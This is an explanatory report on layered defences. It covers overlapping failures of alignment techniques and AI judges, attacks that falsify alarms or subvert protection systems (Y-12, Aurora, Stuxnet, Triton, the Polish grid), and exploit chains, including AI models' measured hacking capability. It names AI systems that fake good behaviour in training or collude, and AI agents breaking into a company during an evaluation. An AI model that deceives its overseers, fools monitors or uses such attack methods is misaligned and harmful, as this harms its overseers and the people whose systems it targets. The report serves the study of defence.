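Nobody has a record of failures to count for methods meant to keep much more capable AI systems safe, so Dung and Mai tried to work out by argument how much the methods' failures would overlap. They took seven alignment techniques (ways of training or building an AI system so that it doesn't cause harm) and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The conditions include AI systems that learn early in training to fake good behaviour, AI systems that collude, and sudden jumps in ability.

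Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current practice: training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI model's ratings, and training it under the supervision of a weaker model. Dung and Mai judged that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. They considered debate and representation engineering more promising. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai judged that at least one of these two avoids every condition on the list except dangerous generalisation, in which a model behaves well in training and badly in new situations.

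These entries are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call "highly exploratory and uncertain". They ran no experiment, and a list of shared conditions doesn't give a value for ρ. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception, yet one might fail rarely and the other often, or each might fail with different models. Techniques with no listed condition in common might still fail together for a reason nobody has thought of. The classification is also hard to apply consistently. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems. Dung and Mai warn in the text that these systems may deceive or collude, but in their summary table they mark the technique as safe from both.

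The analysis is still useful as a list of possible common causes to test. It gives a good reason to distrust estimates that multiply the failure rates of three similar training methods, but it can't be used to calculate the correct combined rate.

### What a correlated layer still adds

Correlation reduces the value of an extra layer but seldom removes it, because the second layer usually still blocks some of what the first one misses. If two layers each miss 10% and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the second stops 63% of what gets past the first, compared with 90% if they were uncorrelated. In Yang's test, the second judge still halved the number of missed actions. A company that can afford another judge may reasonably buy one, as long as it doesn't count the judge as a tenfold improvement in its risk assessment.

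Money for another judge often does more good when spent on a different kind of layer, and a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to which one to choose. Yang took each possible trio from four judges and counted how many of its misses an additional layer would catch. Across the four trios, the remaining judge caught 22 in total and the rule filter caught 86, counting referrals to a human as misses. An extra pack of rules cut the filter's own miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the combined system, because the judges already stopped all the extra actions it caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own but caught nine that the judges had let through. A buyer should therefore test a candidate layer on the cases that get past the existing layers.

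What the layers depend on also matters. Ghanem notes that two AI systems from different companies can still share training data, an ancestor model, or the software that connects them to their tools, among other things. Mathematical proofs and conventional programs that check code for particular faults don't share a language model's blind spots, but they cover only the faults that someone designed them to cover. If the specification permits something harmful, a program can do it and still pass every check. Ghanem's argument is theoretical, but it is consistent with the missile experiment, where an ambiguous specification caused errors in many of the programs.

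People can supply a different kind of check from the AI's, but only if the company organises their work so that they actually check. Reviewers who read the AI's verdict before looking at the evidence tend to adopt its assumptions, much as guards can come to rely on one another. Asking reviewers for their opinion before showing them the AI's verdict takes little effort and preserves some of the difference between the two checks.

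Ghanem also proposes a direct measurement for a writer and a checker. The tester plants flaws that the writer had no part in making, and compares how often the checker misses those with how often it misses the writer's own. If it misses 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the writer's, mistakes get through three times as often as the product rule predicts. For AI systems, the measurement has to be repeated because companies keep replacing the models. Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that different language models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Two judges that catch different mistakes this year may therefore miss more of the same ones after the next upgrade, even if each has improved.

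## Attacks on the alarms and protection systems themselves

Many layers can't stop an attack by themselves, but the formulas for layered protection assume that each layer either stops an attack or lets it through. A fence sensor or a pressure gauge only signals that something is wrong, and a guard or a valve then has to act on the signal. An adversary can defeat such a layer by falsifying the signal or preventing the response.

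Suppose that in one layer of defence, a sensor detects 95% of intruders, guards take 95% of genuine alarms seriously, and they arrive in time in 95% of those cases. The layer then stops only 86% of intruders. An attacker has to get past every layer, but needs to defeat only one of these steps in each.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. Early on 28 July 2012, three antiwar activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences around the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the site, and its Office of Inspector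 General interviewed guards and officials and published its findings a month later in *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

The alarms worked, and the guards knew immediately that several had gone off, but the fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been out of service for about six months. An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera instead. The rules forbade this unless the camera was locked in position, partly because an intruder can watch where a moving camera points and stay out of view. The camera showed the activists breaching the barriers, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work, because crews often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to reach the scene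 noticed the activists only when they walked up to his car and surrendered.

A senior official told the investigators that false alarms may have made the guards complacent. If a site has ten false alarms a night and one real intrusion in ten years, a guard who ignores every alarm is wrong about once in 36,500 alarms. The activists did not exploit this, but a more calculating intruder could shake the fence every night until the guards stopped responding.

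Officials had also come to treat guards as a substitute for broken equipment. They received a daily list of what was out of order, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults. Routine tests checked only that a device was sending a signal. One feature would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the security zone, but it had failed, and nobody knew how long ago. The quarterly reports to headquarters rated the site's security highly because they relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

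The activists had come to protest and never got inside the building, so the break-in is weak evidence about what armed thieves could have achieved. Repairing the system proved difficult. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the American watchdog group POGO, describes a later inspector general's report on an upgrade that cost more than $50 million. The project's own managers thought the new system needed extensive re-engineering.

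### When more guards provide less security

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards can make a site less secure, and gave three reasons.

A guard can be a common cause of failure, because an insider may be able to switch off several layers of protection at once. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. Adding guards makes it more likely that at least one is willing to help an attacker. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing, the chance is about 10% for a force of 100 and 18% for a force of 200.

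Sagan's next reason is shirking. Suppose a guard working alone investigates 90% of alarms. If a second guard joins and each investigates only 60%, trusting the other to handle the rest, the chance that at least one of them investigates an alarm falls to 84%. Adding the second guard helps only if both still investigate more than about 68% of alarms.

The remaining reason is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because one feels better protected. Y-12 may provide examples. An official defended leaving out an extra barrier around the uranium building on the grounds that the building itself was so secure, although others blamed the budget. Headquarters justified cuts in security spending partly by citing better technology, and the guard contractor then cancelled nightly patrols inside the buildings.

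Sagan's argument shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that adding guards is usually a mistake. Bunn made this point in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, noting that more guards might still bring a large benefit. The paper also added side effects to Sagan's list, such as guards losing the sense that they are valued members of a team, and cited some evidence of such effects at American plants after 2001. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system based on Sagan's hypotheses and found support for two of the three. A simulation can show that such effects are enough to make a site less secure, but not how often real guards behave this way. At Y-12, the cuts in patrols suggest that too few guards can be as much of a problem as too many.

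### A generator wrecked by its own switch

An attacker may be able to damage an industrial plant by using its own protective equipment. A generator connected to the power grid has to turn in step with it. A circuit breaker, which is a large switch, can disconnect the generator to protect it from a fault. Once disconnected, the generator drifts out of step, and if the breaker closes again at the wrong moment, the grid wrenches the heavy rotor back into step.

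In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory did this deliberately in the Aurora test. According to Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed*, a 5,000-horsepower diesel engine drove the generator. After more than a dozen jolts, white smoke filled the room and the engine was fit only for scrap. Instruments recorded twisting forces up to five times normal. The test attacked the strength margin of the shaft and its coupling, which engineers had sized for normal running and ordinary faults.

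The generator's protection also had a time margin. Protective relays, which monitor the current and operate the breaker, average their readings and wait briefly before acting so that they don't disconnect the generator at every flicker. Zeller (2010), in *Myth or Reality*, estimated that typical protection takes about a quarter of a second to respond, and an Aurora attack can be over by then. Like the guards at Y-12, the relays tolerate small disturbances because false alarms are disruptive, and an attacker who knows how much they tolerate can stay within that limit.

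Zeller examined 14 kinds of protection commonly found on a modern generator. Ten would not act against the attack with typical settings, and the other four would act only in some circumstances. Having many protections therefore added little, because engineers had designed nearly all of them for other kinds of fault.

Sources disagree about how much protection was active during the test. Zeller (2011) wrote in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* that the team had disabled the synchronism check, which stops a breaker from closing when the two sides are out of step. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* maintains that all the usual protection was on, including this check. Zeller works for a company that makes relays, so he has an interest in showing that relays can solve the problem. But he agrees that standard protection isn't enough against a well-executed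 attack, partly because an attacker can use a breaker elsewhere on the grid, where the generator's own synchronism check can't detect the mismatch.

The damage stayed within one machine, and monitors on the surrounding grid recorded no noticeable effect. A real attacker would need to know the local network, get access to the right breaker and choose a suitable moment. Zeller recommends checking synchronism at every breaker that could separate the generator from the grid.

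### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz between 2007 and 2010. The plant's thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas in fast, fragile rotors, broke so often that Iran had built a protection system to keep production going. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the rest. If this raised the pressure in the remaining machines, an exhaust valve released the surplus gas.

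In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) worked out from the code how an early version of Stuxnet took over this protection system. Stuxnet closed the valves through which gas left the centrifuges while more gas kept flowing in, which reduced the margin between the actual gas pressure and the pressure that harms a rotor. It also kept the exhaust valves shut, probably by changing the pressure sensors' calibration. Before the attack, it recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, which it then replayed in a loop to the control program and the operators' screens. The alarms, the exhaust valves and the operators were separate protections, but they all depended on pressure readings that the attackers could falsify.

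A later version of Stuxnet, from 2009, attacked the margin in rotor speed by raising the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. The stress in a spinning rotor grows with the square of its speed, so this 34% increase raised the stress by 80%. To survive, a rotor would have needed a safety factor of at least 1.8 at its normal speed. About a month later, Stuxnet slowed the rotors almost to a standstill and sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

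During the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the normal control program, so the stored speeds stopped updating and any screen connected to the controller would have shown the last normal value. Rotor speed is constant in ordinary operation, so a frozen number looked right. Many accounts claim that Stuxnet also replayed recorded readings during this attack, but Langner found that it didn't need to. The attackers had no way to falsify the sound of the centrifuges. Langner points out that workers could have heard 164 of them slowing down if they had taken off their protective headsets.

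The attackers deliberately limited the damage. The pressure attack monitored the centrifuges and stopped before the gas turned solid, because solid gas would have destroyed hundreds of machines at once and made the sabotage obvious. Langner infers that the aim was to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make the engineers doubt their own competence. He estimates that well over half the development cost went into concealment. The plant's tolerance for broken machines also helped hide the attack, because operators were used to seeing the grey dots that marked centrifuges cut off by the valves. It is uncertain how much harm Stuxnet did, since nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and some of the breakdowns may have had other causes.

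### Triton and the last automatic defence

Many chemical plants have safety controllers that are separate from the controllers that run production. The safety controllers intervene only if pressure, temperature or another measurement passes a set limit, when they shut the plant down to prevent an explosion or a leak of toxic gas.

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, could change the safety program while the controllers appeared to work normally. The attackers could then have pushed the process beyond its limits without triggering an automatic shutdown, leaving only the operators and any mechanical protection to prevent an accident.

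Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and compared results. This works well against random failure, because two healthy processors can outvote a faulty one, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who changes the program, since all three processors receive the change. As Langner had written four years earlier, engineers never designed the reliability features of safety systems to withstand a cyber attack. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

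In August 2017, a mismatch between the processors caused the controllers to shut the plant down, and investigators then discovered the malware. The attackers had probably triggered the shutdown by mistake. One controller had already tripped in June, but the first investigation treated this as an equipment fault, which gave the attackers another two months. The controllers were designed to shut the plant down if their electronics might be faulty, and this exposed the attack. This is only modestly reassuring, because an attacker who tested the malware more thoroughly on similar controllers might have avoided the mismatch.

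### Failures that coincide on purpose

Engineers who assess a dangerous plant often use the single-failure criterion, which requires that no single component failure can cause unacceptable harm. In a post on his company's website, Langner objects that many analysts stop there. When he asks what would happen if another critical component failed at the same time, they often answer that this is outside their assumptions.

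Multiplying failure probabilities can be reasonable when failures are random. If three independent safety devices are each out of order one day in a thousand, all three will be out of order on the same day about once in 2.7 million years. But such estimates, based on years of maintenance records, don't cover an attacker who can reach all three devices, because he can choose the day they fail. He can also stage the failures, for example by disabling an alarm in March and overheating the tank in June.

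Langner, who sells software for analysing such combinations, argues that engineers already have the technology to do it and that it "isn't even particularly difficult". The task is probably harder than he implies, because a plant with 1,000 critical components has about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. Engineers can reduce the work by identifying which components an intruder could reach from the same computer or with the same password, and then assuming that all of them fail in the most harmful order.

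### Valves and trips without software

Some protections have no software to attack. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, and no message can change the spring's strength. A hardwired trip uses a simple electrical circuit to cut the power when a switch detects a dangerous condition. If Langner's attacker disables every computer in the plant but the relief valve still works, the vessel shouldn't burst. Zeller suggests adding a second relay to the generator's breaker, in a different location and with no communications link, so that a hacker can't close the breaker by controlling only the main relay.

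This is the best answer to Langner's argument, because these devices don't share the weakness that lets an intruder disable the others. But each one protects against only one kind of harm. A relief valve would not have prevented the speed attack at Natanz or the twisting forces in the Aurora test. An ordinary relief valve would not have stopped the pressure attack at Natanz either, because the uranium gas turns solid at about a tenth of atmospheric pressure, and a valve that vents to the open air can't open while the pressure outside is higher than inside.

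An attacker can also stay below the level that triggers the device. Stuxnet was meant to wear out rotors rather than destroy them all at once, and a mechanical trip set at the breaking point would have allowed much of that wear.

The size of a relief valve may depend on the assumption that Langner criticises. Engineers generally don't size relief valves to handle two unrelated causes of high pressure at once. Suppose the worst single fault lets 8 tonnes of gas an hour into a vessel, and the relief valve can release 10. An attacker who creates two such faults lets in 16 tonnes an hour, and the pressure keeps rising even though the valve works perfectly. The valve is still immune to hacking, but an attacker who controls the equipment around it can exceed its safety margin.

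Simple devices also need upkeep. A valve can corrode and stick, and a worker may bypass a trip during maintenance and forget to restore it. If the device has no communications link, nobody may notice until the next inspection. A plant owner who uses hardwired protection therefore has to pay for regular tests, and for a new calculation of what each device must withstand if an attacker controls everything else.

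### Thirty power sites in one day

On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell, attackers struck more than 30 energy sites in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, covers the attacks on wind and solar farms and on a large plant that produces heat and electricity. In August 2026, its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed that the attackers had also struck a smaller heat plant.

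| Target | What the attackers did | Result | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Damaged remote-control equipment and, in two cases, protection relays | Grid operators lost contact with the sites | The farms kept generating without remote control |
| Plant heating homes for nearly 500,000 customers | Tried to wipe its computers after months of spying | The wiping attack failed | Security software detected and blocked it |
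| Plant heating homes for about 50,000 people | Stopped industrial controllers and locked them with passwords | A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down | Staff reset the controllers and reloaded backups |

The attack on the farms was a staged, simultaneous failure, which a single-failure analysis leaves out. The national grid's margin was still large enough, as CERT Polska reports that the power system would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. A grid keeps reserves in case a large power station fails, and these can also cover many small losses at once if the total stays within the reserve. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister's claim that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, but CERT Polska's findings about the farms don't support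 that.

A protection relay detects a short circuit and isolates it, so operators may not notice that a relay is disabled until a short circuit occurs. The attackers who damaged the relays did not cause a short circuit, but someone who wanted to destroy equipment could disable the relays first and then cause one.

Staff at the smaller heat plant first blamed the shutdown on a contractor, because maintenance work was under way, and reported it for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and took more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. The attackers had entered through a wind farm and crossed a private mobile network that energy companies used to communicate with remote sites. Any device on the network could contact any other, and a controller at the heat plant still had its factory password. Many companies had trusted this network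 because it was separate from the internet, so an intruder could use it to move between otherwise unconnected sites.

The attackers destroyed much of the evidence, and the staff unknowingly deleted more when they reset the controllers. One router kept its records only because it ran an old version of its software. Without those records and the suspicious timing, the shutdown might still be recorded as a contractor's error. Plant owners who estimate the risk of sabotage from known attacks should expect that some of their recorded accidents were unrecognised sabotage.

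These attackers had far less control over the machinery than the creators of Stuxnet. They relied largely on default passwords, and where an operator's computer at a wind farm had a different one, they failed to guess it and the computer survived. Also, if their automated attack on the farms failed on one device, it didn't continue to the others in the same part of the network. An attacker who could adapt to each unexpected device would probably have damaged more.

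## Chains of software exploits and what AI attackers change

The attackers in Poland got a long way with default passwords, but breaking into an up-to-date phone or server usually takes an exploit, a technique that uses a software flaw to do something the attacker has no permission to do. One exploit is rarely enough, because the makers of operating systems expect some flaws to remain and add protections that limit what an attacker can do with each. Attackers therefore build exploit chains, in which each step gets them past the next layer. Each flaw has traditionally taken skilled people days or weeks of work, and that effort was part of the protection.

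### Four layers in an ordinary computer

Many exploits begin with a buffer overflow or a similar error that lets an attacker write to memory he shouldn't be able to change. In the simplest attack, he sends the program data that contains instructions, then makes the program run them. Non-executable memory prevents this by marking each area of memory as either writable or executable, but never both, so the data he writes can't run as code.

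Attackers got round this layer by redirecting the program to useful instructions already in its memory instead of sending their own. Address randomisation makes this harder by loading the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so attackers don't know where to redirect it.

Sandboxing and privilege separation limit the damage an attacker can do after taking over a program. A browser runs code from web pages in a sandbox, a compartment with almost no access to files or devices. Privilege separation gives each user and program only certain rights, and reserves full control for the administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker using a malicious web page may therefore have to learn where things are in memory, take over the part of the browser that displays pages, escape from the sandbox and gain control of the kernel, and each step may need its own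 flaw.

### What sixteen random bits are worth

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) measured how long address randomisation holds up against guessing in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*. They attacked Apache, a widely used web server, on a Linux computer that also had non-executable memory. They added a buffer overflow to Apache similar to a real one in an Oracle product. The attack needed the location of one library of standard functions, which was randomised with 16 bits, giving 65,536 possible positions.

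A wrong guess crashed only the process handling the request. The server then started a new process with the same layout, so the attacker could rule out positions one at a time. In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average and at most 810.

With n random bits and a fixed layout, an attacker needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 guesses on average, about half the number of positions. If the layout changes after every guess, he can't cross anything off and needs 2ⁿ. Changing the layout constantly therefore only doubles the work, which is what a single extra bit would do. More bits help far more:

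| Random bits | Average guesses with a fixed layout | Time at the speed of the 2004 test |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33,000 | 216 seconds |
| 20 | 524,000 | 1 hour |
| 28 | 134 million | 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 115 years |

The 32-bit computers of the time could randomise at most about 20 bits without major changes. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40, and considered this enough to rule out guessing over a network. Their test conditions favoured the attacker, because the two computers shared a fast local network and Apache could run 150 processes at once. Even if each guess took a hundred times as long, though, guessing 16 bits would still take only six hours.

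Shacham and colleagues doubted that an alarm would stop the attack, even though thousands of crashes should be easy to notice. An administrator can't diagnose the problem in under four minutes, and a program that shuts the server down after a few crashes lets anyone take it offline by causing them. Blocking the sender fails if the attacker controls thousands of hijacked computers and uses each one once. If the alarm tolerates nine crashes a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute without triggering it.

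If a lenient alarm holds the attacker to nine guesses a minute, however, guessing 16 bits takes two and a half days, so the alarm only delays the attack. Guessing 40 bits at that rate takes more than 100,000 years, which effectively stops it.

Extra random bits protect only against guessing. The system moves a whole library as one block, so an attacker who learns the address of one function in it can calculate all the others. A flaw that leaks one address defeats 40 random bits as easily as 16. On modern computers, attackers therefore often add such a leak to the chain.

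### Four unknown flaws in an iPhone

In 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky found spyware on its own staff's iPhones and named the attack Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky's Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) reconstructed the exploit chain and called it the most sophisticated they had ever seen. It used four zero-days and didn't require the phone's owner to click on anything.

The attackers sent a message with an attachment that the phone processed without displaying. A flaw in font handling let them run code, and a kernel flaw then gave them access to all of the phone's memory. As a further layer of defence, recent iPhones have hardware that protects the most sensitive parts of kernel memory even from someone who controls the rest. The attackers bypassed it through a hardware feature that Apple's own software never used. They then opened an invisible web page to check that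 they had the right victim, broke into the browser with a fourth flaw, and used the kernel and hardware flaws again to install the spyware. Kaspersky's *Connecting the dots* counts five flaws in the operation, four of them zero-days.

Schneier (2024) writes in *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* that the kernel flaw alone would have given full control of most other devices. The iPhone's extra layer forced the attackers to find one more secret but did not stop them, and they could then use that secret on every vulnerable phone. The feature was protected only by outsiders not knowing how to use it, and Larin and colleagues could not explain how the attackers had learned of it.

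### Fifty runs at a four-step chain

Many exploits fail some of the time, for example because they depend on where the system happens to place data in memory. Suppose a chain has four steps, each of which works half the time, and a failure at any step ends the run. All four succeed in 1 run out of 16, or about 6%. A defender might find this reassuring. But if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

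1 − (15/16)⁵⁰ = 0.96

A fifth layer that also stops half of all attempts lowers the success rate per run to 1 in 32. The attacker then has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 runs, and 100 runs bring that chance back to 96%. The layer doubles his work but doesn't limit what he can achieve.

An alarm can set such a limit if it ends the attack. Let s be the chance that a run succeeds, and d the chance that a failed run leads to the defender shutting the attacker out for good. Each run ends in success, in detection or in neither, and after neither the attacker tries again. However long he continues, his chance of ever succeeding is

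s / (s + (1 − s)d)

With s = 1/16 and d = 1/5, this is one in four.

| Defence | Chance of success within 50 runs | Chance with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 96% | 100% |
| Five layers | 80% | 100% |
| Four layers, 2% of failed runs end the attack | 76% | 77% |
| Four layers, 10% of failed runs end the attack | 40% | 40% |
| Four layers, 20% of failed runs end the attack | 25% | 25% |

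So an alarm that responds to only one failed run in fifty is slightly better than another layer that stops half of all attempts. But the alarm helps only if someone acts on it, and the guards at Y-12 did not act on theirs.

Retries help an attacker more if he keeps his progress after a failure. Suppose a chain has four steps, and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success. If every failure sends him back to the start, he needs an average of 30 attempts at individual steps to complete the chain. If he has to repeat only the step that failed, he needs an average of eight. Defenders who can't prevent a first foothold can still prolong the attack by regularly resetting machines to a clean state.

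An attacker who has a copy of the software can also practise on his own computer, failing hundreds of times without the defender detecting it. Detection is most useful against the steps he can't rehearse, such as finding his way round an unfamiliar network.

Repeating an attack doesn't help if one of its steps can't work on the target. Suppose one of the four steps always works on half of all computers and never on the rest, because their owners have installed a patch. An attacker who tries 50 times on one computer then has only about a 50% chance of succeeding, rather than 96%.

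### Friction and hard barriers

AI models make it easier to retry attacks. In April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it released only to selected companies and open-source developers because of its ability to find and exploit flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such models affect two kinds of protection differently. The team expects that friction, which makes an attack slow, costly or tedious, may become considerably weaker, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and on a large scale. It expects hard barriers, such as non-executable memory and KASLR (address randomisation for the kernel), to remain important.

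These examples don't quite fit, since the same assessment describes several ways past KASLR. In some exploits, the model used one flaw to read an address and another to write to memory. It also found a place where the kernel exposed an address by design. Its attack on the FreeBSD operating system got around non-executable memory by reusing instructions already in the kernel.

Both protections are hard barriers only under certain conditions. Address randomisation with enough bits defeats guessing as long as no address leaks. Non-executable memory stops an attacker from running his own instructions, but he can still reuse existing ones in a different order. More exactly, a hard barrier is a protection that an attacker cannot overcome with more effort of the same kind while its stated assumptions hold, so a persistent attacker will test those assumptions instead.

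### What Mythos Preview achieved, and where it stopped

The assessment covers successes and failures against a range of systems:

| Target | Result | Reported effort | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for security | A 27-year-old flaw that lets outsiders crash the machine | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs | No control of the machine |
| FreeBSD file server | Full control from anywhere on the internet | Several hours | The usual protections did not cover this flaw |
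| Linux, one known flaw | An ordinary user gained full control | Under $1,000, half a day | Needed a permission that most hardened machines disable |
| Linux, two known flaws | The same | Under $2,000, less than a day | The same |
| A web browser | A web page that could write to the kernel | Not stated | People worked with the model to extend the chain |
| Linux, flaws reachable over a network | No working exploit | Several thousand scans | Layered defences held |
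| Virtual machine monitor, which separates customers on a shared computer | A flaw, but no working exploit | Not stated | The flaw could still crash the host |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would find it. The realistic cost is therefore the cost of the whole search, which also produced several dozen other findings. An attacker with $20,000 to spend can accept a method that fails in 999 of 1,000 runs.

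The flaw had been in FreeBSD for 17 years. FreeBSD had protections against this kind of overflow, but they didn't stop this one. One is a stack canary, a marker value next to vulnerable data that reveals when something has overwritten it. But FreeBSD's compiler added canaries only to functions that handled a certain type of data, and this function used another type. FreeBSD also didn't randomise the kernel's location. The last obstacle was an identifier with about four billion possible values, but the server gave anyone who asked most of the information needed to work it out. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have judged the flaw harmless from the code alone, because they would have expected a canary to stop it.

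On Linux, layered defences stopped the model's remote attacks but not its local ones. The model wrote nearly a dozen exploits that chained two, three or four flaws to give an ordinary user full control. It also found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but could not turn any of them into a working exploit. This failure is the best evidence in the assessment that layered defences still work, though it applies to one model and one budget.

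These prices matter to anyone who classifies attackers by budget. RAND's second class of attacker, a capable person working for weeks, has $10,000, enough for five exploits at $2,000 each, the price of the more expensive of the two Linux exploits. The comparison is rough, because both exploits started from known flaws and the attacker would need access to a restricted model. But some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit in the morning, so an attacker's skill may soon matter less than RAND assumes.

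Anthropic was testing its own product, and few outsiders could check the results. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when it published, so it withheld the details. It released digital fingerprints of the unpublished reports, which will later prove that the reports existed at the time but not that they were correct. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

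Given known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs from web pages, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. This is a large gain in skill at one step, but the test left out the browser's sandbox and its other layers of defence, so we can't tell from it how often the model would have completed a chain.

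### Measuring exploits one layer at a time

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a test led by university researchers. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed version and its fix, and has to build an exploit. With six tries at each flaw, Mythos Preview got past a sandbox inside V8 and ran code of its choice in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions. Such an exploit gives control of one browser tab, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox.

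ExploitGym is broader, with 898 known flaws in Linux, V8 and many other programs. Given two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%) and reached the goal without using it in another 69. The model therefore failed about three-quarters of the tasks, even though it was shown the flaw and the testers had switched off protections such as KASLR. It might have done better with more time.

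A change in reliability may matter as much as the totals. For one V8 flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while the model's version worked almost every time. An attacker with a reliable exploit doesn't need 50 runs, so the defender gets only one chance to notice him. If no runs fail, the alarm in the arithmetic above, which catches a fifth of failed runs, detects nothing.

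### A 32-step attack on an undefended network

Breaking into one computer is usually only the start of an attack on a company. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

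In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first results and 3 of 10 in the May post. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

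With only ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview would come out at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five, even if the two versions were equally good. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

Small gains at each step greatly increase the chance of completing a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% success rate on each to finish three times in ten. At 98.4%, it would finish six times in ten.

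For the same reason, a long attack gives defenders many chances to interrupt it. But the simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the tests didn't penalise a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The networks were also small, and the attacker started with access to the network. AISI says it can't tell from these tests whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

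If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the attacker out, only 19% of attacks would get through all the steps unnoticed. A model that finishes 60% of its runs on an undefended network would then finish about 12%. This may overestimate the effect of an alarm, because a model might act more quietly on a defended network than on one where noise has no consequences.

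AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its tests, but in July 2026 it still listed active defenders, defensive software and penalties for alerts as missing from its ranges. These completion rates therefore don't show how often AI agents would succeed against real companies. But agents can break into a real company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026.

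### Defenders with the same models

Much of a network's protection doesn't depend on making attacks tedious. If a database accepts commands only from certain accounts, and its software enforces the rule correctly, it will refuse every command a model sends from another account, however many it sends. Segmentation divides a network so that machines in one part can't contact those in another. The Polish energy companies' shared mobile network lacked it, so an intruder could go from a wind farm to a heat plant. To get past these controls, an attacker needs a stolen account, a permitted route or a flaw in the software that enforces them. Such a flaw is a real possibility, since Mythos Preview found several ways to bypass the login checks of web applications completely.

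Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Carlini and colleagues expect this to favour defenders in the long run, after a difficult transition. They point to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers became a standard tool for securing open-source software, despite early fears that they would mainly help attackers.

Anderson's example, in which Paddy, a small attacker, and Brian, a huge defender, search the same software with its million bugs, suggests how both parts of this prediction could be right. Suppose AI makes both of them faster by the same factor, and Brian repairs every bug he finds at once:

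| Speed-up for both | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Of these, bugs Brian has not found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 9 |
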